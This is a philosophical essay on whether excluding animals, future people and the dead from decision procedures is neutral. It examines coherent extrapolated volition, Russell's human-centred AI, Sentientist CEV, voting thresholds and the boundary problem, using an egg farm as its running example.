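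Researchers could test a model's claims about what hens want as they would a human proxy's, by having it predict the result of a preference test. The test would have to be new, because a model trained on accounts of cows pushing gates to reach pasture can report how much cows value pasture without being any good at working it out. The fifty-year trial, in which people alive now grade predictions from 1976, would need a model trained only on text written by 1976, because today's models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people now want.

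## Whether leaving absent parties out is neutral

A farm that distrusts every possible proxy for its hens could do without one. Step 7 of the objection recommends this, on the grounds that any proxy would depend on its designer's values. The recommendation is attractive if leaving a party out adds none of the designer's values, and people who believe that often call exclusion neutral. "Neutral" can mean at least three things here.

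### Three meanings of neutral

A procedure is *neutral on who matters* if using it requires no judgment about whose interests count. It is *neutral in effect* if its results favour no one. It is *neutral as common ground* if people with different values could all accept it as a default.

Leaving absent parties out isn't neutral on who matters. If software rates each plan by its profit plus w times the hens' welfare, deleting the welfare term gives the same ratings as setting w to zero. A designer who thinks a weight of 0.33 expresses a value judgment must, to be consistent, think the same of zero. In the earlier example, where a policy helps 100 people and harms 1,000 hens, a weight of zero lets the policy pass no matter how badly the hens suffer.

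Not knowing how much hens matter doesn't justify setting w to zero, though the designer might defend that choice as modest. If he thought w was equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, his best single estimate would be 0.2.

Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) applies the point to AI. Developers use several methods to steer a language model's behaviour, and each requires them to decide what counts as harm. If they train a model to avoid racism and sexism but don't train it to consider animals' suffering, they have assumed that they may ignore that suffering. The article calls this exclusion "not technical, but normative".

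Exclusion isn't neutral in effect either, because decisions affect absent parties whether or not anyone considers them. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, discusses Thomas Jefferson's proposal that every law, including the constitution, expire after 19 years so that no generation would bind the next. Rose objects that this would still impose a value, self-determination, on people who might have been happy with an inherited constitution. It would also leave the next generation free to bind the one after it. And even if laws expired, each generation would still affect later ones through the climate, nuclear waste and its influence on who gets born.

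Including absent parties isn't neutral in effect either. If the hens get more space, eggs will probably cost more. Any plan for the farm will suit some parties better than others, so neither excluding absent parties nor representing them by proxy can be neutral in effect.

Exclusion is more likely to be neutral in the sense that opposing sides could accept it as a starting point. The egg producer and the abolitionist may never agree on how much a hen matters, but they might agree to start with a procedure that includes only people and argue about hens within it.

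### Why CEV starts with living people

The most developed case for leaving absent parties out is Yudkowsky's defence of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV works from the wishes of all living humans, but not those of animals, dead people or future people. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to impose as little of themselves as possible, so he needed a reason for excluding the others.

Arbital first warns that a designer who includes animals from the start could make an error permanent. Including them would be an error if people who knew more and had thought longer wouldn't want animals to have a say. If those people would want this, an AI that follows their wishes will give animals a say anyway. Yudkowsky took the same approach to chimpanzees in 2004, when he proposed starting with the people then alive and letting them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

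The article also warns that animals' extrapolated wishes might be alarming. Caring about a hen's welfare doesn't commit anyone to letting a vastly more intelligent version of her help run the world. In the article's example, animals outvote humans and choose a future in which they become God-Emperors and rule other animals that suffer.

People who care about animals can still use their own share of influence to protect them. According to the article, this is fair because programmers have no particular reason to favor someone who wants animals protected automatically over someone who doesn't.

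Finally, "everyone alive" is what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out. Living people can support a project, obstruct it or fight over it, so its designers have to offer them something they will accept. Animals can't do any of this, and neither can the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who in the article's words "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

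Arbital admits that two of these arguments, taken alone, would also let the programmers include only themselves, since including strangers might be a mistake too and strangers' extrapolated wishes might also contain something horrible. The case therefore depends heavily on what living people would accept.

The argument about mistakes also relies on a controversial view of ethics. The article holds that if people's extrapolated wishes would not include animals, then including them "wasn't right". This follows if the right thing for people to do is whatever they would want after ideal reflection. But if a hen's pain matters regardless of what humans would conclude, then humans could still be wrong after ideal reflection, and CEV would have no way to correct the error.

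The worry about alarming preferences applies only to some kinds of inclusion. A designer can give weight to the health of a hen's lungs, or appoint a guardian to enforce a limit on ammonia, without asking what the hen would want as a superintelligence. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals? Alas, Not Yet*, argues more broadly against giving moral value to all sentient animals, because a system that did so would be very hard to build without causing human extinction, the loss of many animal species, ecological collapse or something ludicrous. This is a serious objection to giving every insect a full share in governing the planet, but a much weaker one to giving hens some weight in decisions on an egg farm.

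It is also doubtful that "everyone alive, equally" stands out as clearly as Arbital suggests. The commenter who listed rival rules under the article thought none of them was a strong Schelling point. The commenter added that the natural way to prevent a fight would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost all researchers, investors and regulators, who are especially able to cause trouble.

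Equal shares for living people therefore reflect both the balance of power and a moral view that all living humans deserve an equal say. That view is attractive, but if morality helps decide who gets a share, a critic can ask why only humans do.

### Counting animals through people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, also proposes machines that serve humans alone. A machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them mainly from human behaviour.

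Animals still have some value here because people care about them. If a million people would be upset to learn how hens live, their distress gives the machine a reason to improve the hens' lives. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, reports that Russell thinks this might be enough, especially since a machine would be less short-sighted than people. Russell also doubts that humans should build a machine that cares about animals directly, because it would care about them more than humans do.

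That position is reasonable if a machine ought to serve the people who build and use it. But it assumes that people care the right amount, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks people care too little about hens will want the machine to give hens more weight than people do.

Indirect inclusion also makes the treatment of hens depend on what people know. A shopper might hate the thought of a crowded hen house but buy the cheapest eggs because she has never seen one. A machine that judged only by her purchases would conclude that she doesn't mind the crowding. Russell's machine could do better, since it treats behaviour as evidence of preferences and could work out that she is badly informed. But if she saw the hen house and still didn't mind, the machine would have no reason to help the hens on her account, even if they were in agony.

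### A CEV of men only

Moret asks readers to imagine a CEV that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company building the AI. In the first case, women would count only as far as men cared about them after long reflection. Most people would reject this proposal even though men might well decide to treat women as equals, because the chance that men wouldn't is too great.

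Animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, and Moret thinks their prospects are worse. Humans tend to care most about those close and similar to them, so men would probably show more concern for women than humans would for hens. Moret also treats factory farming as evidence. If men had farmed women on that scale, we would be much less willing to trust the men's extrapolated wishes. Nobody knows what the extrapolated wishes would be in either case, but humans' treatment of animals gives some reason for concern.

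The comparison is a stronger objection to the claim that an excluded group is safe because others may care about it than to the argument from agreement. Women would have good reason to oppose a men-only AI and could make it very hard to build, whereas hens could not. Arbital can therefore reject a CEV of men without including hens.

It then has trouble with powerless people, because CEV includes infants and members of uncontacted tribes, who can't oppose the project any more than hens can. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people seems more jerkish than ignoring the dead, they will live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

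Some of these reasons also apply to animals. A young tortoise may live to see the AI's future, and a dog's owners might take offence on its behalf, while an uncontacted tribe may have no outside relatives to complain for it. "All living humans" is a simpler boundary than "all living beings that can feel", but Moret points out that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating one person's wishes would be simpler still. On what seems jerkish, Moret notes that people in the past might have felt no discomfort about leaving out many powerless humans.

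Arbital could answer that infants and tribespeople have human minds, so their extrapolated wishes are less likely to be strange. This is plausible for tribespeople but harder to argue for infants. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that extrapolating an infant's wishes in isolation might produce a "super-infant" that never became recognisably human. He expected everyone else's wishes to prevent this. A designer who includes infants on that basis needs some further reason to exclude chimpanzees.

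Moret's alternative, *Sentientist CEV*, would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, including any sentient AI systems. A being would qualify if there were a non-negligible chance that it was sentient. Moret expects that if predators' extrapolated wishes were violent, their potential victims' desire not to suffer would outweigh those wishes.

Sentientist CEV isn't neutral on who matters either. It removes humans' power to decide whether animals count, but the designer still has to choose what chance of sentience is negligible and how much weight to give each being's wishes. If every ant had as much influence as a person, humans would have almost none.

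### What ten voters in a hundred can protect

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that under CEV, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital concludes that people who care about animals don't need to seize control of the AI, since even a small group could decide the outcome if it felt strongly and the rest had little to gain from hurting animals.

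Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal to crowd hens more tightly, and the hens have no standing. Ten voters care about the hens. The other 90 don't, and each would gain 1 unit of welfare from cheaper eggs.

With one vote each, the proposal passes by 90 to 10, however strongly the ten feel. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a broader class of rules, under which an AI must choose any option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51 of the 100 voters agreed about everything, their favourite would win every such vote, and nobody outside the majority could protect anyone.

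Now suppose the rule adds up gains and losses. If the proposal would cost each of the ten c units of distress, they can stop it when

10c > 90, which means c > 9.

Each of them has to care more than nine times as much about the hens as each of the others does about cheaper eggs. If a share s of the voters cares, the required ratio is (1 − s)/s:

| Voters who care | How many times as strongly each must care |
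|---|---|
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 5% | more than 19 |
| 1% | more than 99 |

This calculation leaves out the hens' suffering. If the new cages hurt them twice as much, the result would change only if the ten noticed and minded more.

Arbital also draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view has limited influence and can concentrate it on the decisions most important to it. If each voter has 100 points to divide among all the decisions the group will ever make, and the 90 each put 2 points toward cheaper eggs, their total is 180. The ten can win by using 19 points each, for a total of 190.

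Each of the ten then has 81 points left for everything else they want, including things for themselves. If protecting other absent parties took the same number of points, the ten could protect five groups in total but not six. And if the 90 cared enough about eggs to spend 12 points each, their total of 1,080 would beat the ten even if the ten spent every point they had.

According to Arbital, it is fair that people who want animals protected should have to use their own influence to achieve it. That seems right if wanting hens protected is a taste, like wanting a park nearby. But if the hens have a claim of their own, their supporters are using influence to prevent a wrong to someone else, while those who would commit it keep theirs for other things. People would find this odd under a men-only CEV, where sympathetic men would have to use up their influence to keep women safe.

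The result also depends on what happens if the group can't agree. If the old cages stay until everyone accepts a deal, the 90 have to offer the ten something to get the new ones. If the new cages go ahead without a deal, the ten have to offer the 90 something to stop them. The hens' safety could therefore depend on a deadlock rule that nobody wrote with hens in mind.

A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital article in 2023 shows how much such a rule can matter. In Bostrom's original proposal, each party to the negotiation compares any deal with a lottery in which one participant, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who sincerely want to harm others. Suppose 1% of participants would create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create a heaven for all, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is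 worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery gives each ordinary participant an expected value of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than getting nothing, so they would be better off giving up the entire future in exchange for not being tormented. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point.

A designer could instead exclude people who would torment others. But a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post about the same flaw, warns that excluding people, or building in a morality, makes it harder for everyone to agree on what the AI should aim for. Such people can therefore be hard to exclude, because they can refuse to cooperate. A hen has no bargaining power except that of her sympathisers, so she is easy to exclude.

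Those sympathisers could also be excluded. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. CEV's later checks might catch this, but only if the people whose wishes control the checks care enough to object.

### Who votes on who votes

Many democratic theorists would deny that a group should count only if someone with a vote speaks up for it. They accept the *all-affected principle*, which Rose states as the claim that collective decisions should take into account everyone they will affect. A more demanding version gives everyone affected an opportunity to influence the outcome. Hens and future people can benefit directly from the first version, but under the second they would need a proxy, and it is debatable whether a proxy's influence ever counts as theirs.

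The principle's meaning also depends on what "affected" means. On the causal reading, a decision affects anyone whose welfare or opportunities it changes. On the legal reading, it affects those whose legal rights and duties it defines. Beckman adopts the legal reading and argues that today's laws don't bind future people, who will be free to keep or repeal them.

Rose replies that generations overlap. People born just after a law takes effect have to live under it, but they remain a minority for decades. Rose also prefers the causal reading, since repealing a law doesn't undo what it has already caused. The choice between the readings matters even more for hens. Crowding plainly changes a hen's welfare, but a law on cages usually imposes duties on farmers and may give the hen no legal rights.

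Another objection is that future people don't need a say because they will probably be richer than we are. Rose compares this to defending a dictator because his subjects are prosperous. Excluding future people is still undemocratic, though their prosperity may make it less harmful.

Someone has to decide whether to adopt the all-affected principle and how to interpret it. A vote can't settle this on its own because, as Baum pointed out, someone must first decide who votes. Philosophers call this the *boundary problem*.

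Suppose 60 people live above a planned dam and 50 live below it, and they disagree about whether those below should have a vote on building it. Of the people above, 20 say yes and 40 say no, while all 50 below say yes. If only the people above decide, they keep the others out by 40 to 20. If everyone decides, those below get in by 70 to 40. Each result matches the membership that produced it, so we can't use either result to show that its membership was the right one.

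Yudkowsky's plan to let humans vote on whether to include chimpanzees has the same structure. It may be the best available way to begin, but a vote to exclude them would be weak evidence that they should be excluded.

Deciding whom to count is especially hard when a decision creates new beings. Moret points out that an AI aiming to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and let them outvote everyone else. Sentientist CEV prevents this by counting only beings that exist at the time of each decision and adding new ones once they exist. However, this leaves existing beings to decide who will join them. People born in 2150 would have full standing from that year, but others would already have decided how much groundwater to leave them.

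### Two ways to draw the boundary wrongly

Since no vote can supply the first boundary, a designer might choose the one whose likely mistakes do least damage. Let p be the chance that a group really matters, E the cost of wrongly excluding it and I the cost of wrongly including it. Inclusion has the lower expected cost when

pE > (1 − p)I, which means p > I / (E + I).

If wrongly excluding a group is as bad as wrongly including it, the designer should include the group when it is more likely than not to matter. If wrongly excluding it is nine times as bad, a chance above 10% is enough.

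Moret thinks E could be enormous. A civilisation with advanced AI might spread wild animals to other planets or run huge numbers of sentient simulations, and if it ignored their suffering, the total could vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Such a disaster is also easier to inflict on animals and digital minds than on excluded humans, because digital minds may be easy to copy, neglected animals reproduce without help, and people may not be sure that either can suffer.

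But including absent parties could also do great harm. An AI designed to value digital minds might create many of them and then fail to recognise their pain, which an AI indifferent to them would be less likely to do. A programming error might even make it pursue the opposite of what sentient beings want. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also fight the proposal to include all sentient beings, and leave animals worse off than before. Moret gives strong reasons for including all sentient beings if it could be done successfully, but considers it unclear whether anyone should try in practice.

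The formula doesn't include what happens after a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's starting rules should avoid "one-way steps", and one reason to begin with humans is that they can admit others later. That is sound as far as votes are concerned. Once a group has votes, its representatives can use them to resist expulsion. Other forms of inclusion are easier to withdraw:

| Mistake | How to correct the rule | What remains afterwards |
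|---|---|---|
| Excluding a group that matters | Persuade those who gained from the exclusion | Deaths, extinctions and suffering |
| Giving votes to a group that doesn't matter | Win against its representatives | Decisions it should not have swung |
| Giving weight to a group that doesn't matter | Change the number | Money and effort wasted on it |
| Hearing an advocate for a group that doesn't matter | Stop inviting her | Some lost time |

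Exclusion is harder to reverse than it looks. A legislature can usually add a group quickly, but the excluded can't ask it to, and the people who can may profit from leaving things as they are. The harm also accumulates in the meantime, since representing hens next year won't help those that die this year. On the egg farm, hearing an advocate for a few years and then finding out that hens feel nothing would be a much smaller mistake than ignoring them and finding out that they do feel.

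The comparison is less clear for a very powerful AI, where either mistake might be permanent. Animal Ethics warns that systems aligned only with human interests could last for decades or even centuries, with an initial bias that is difficult to reverse. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, denies that designers have to choose between humans and other minds. It recommends backing off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future as the best option for both. Waiting would give people more time to decide whom such a system should include, but it would not settle what to do about hens, whose lives depend on existing rules.

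### A choice that may still be justified

None of this shows that exclusion is wrong. When the egg farm gives no weight to the interests of the gravel in its yard, it assumes that gravel has none. That assumption isn't neutral on who matters, but it is correct. Someone who believes that hens feel nothing can defend excluding them in the same way, and answering him requires evidence about whether they do.

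An owner might also have good reasons not to use a proxy for beings that do matter. A fixed limit on ammonia might protect the hens well enough without one. If two parties have the same interest, as downstream neighbours and their future grandchildren may have in clean water, one spokesman could represent both. The only available proxy might be corrupt, or so badly informed that her advice would make the hens' lives worse. And the owner might prefer an open argument between people to an official answer on the hens' behalf when the question is one like whether a painless death harms a hen, because no experiment could show that the proxy was wrong.

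Each of these reasons has to be true of the case at hand. Unlike the other reasons, a proxy's dependence on its designer's values can't support exclusion by itself, because exclusion depends on those values too. Another owner would have included the hens. If such dependence were enough to make an outcome the designer's will under another name, as step 6 claims, a farm without a proxy would express its owner's will as much as a farm with one.

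A critic can still defend step 7 by showing that exclusion would impose less or do less harm. Suppose the owner checks the vet's predictions against a series of preference tests and finds that they are worse than chance. He would have good grounds to stop asking her what the hens want. But if he dismissed her only because he had chosen her, he would still be deciding the temperature, the lighting and the date of slaughter, and he would have one fewer person to tell him when he was wrong.
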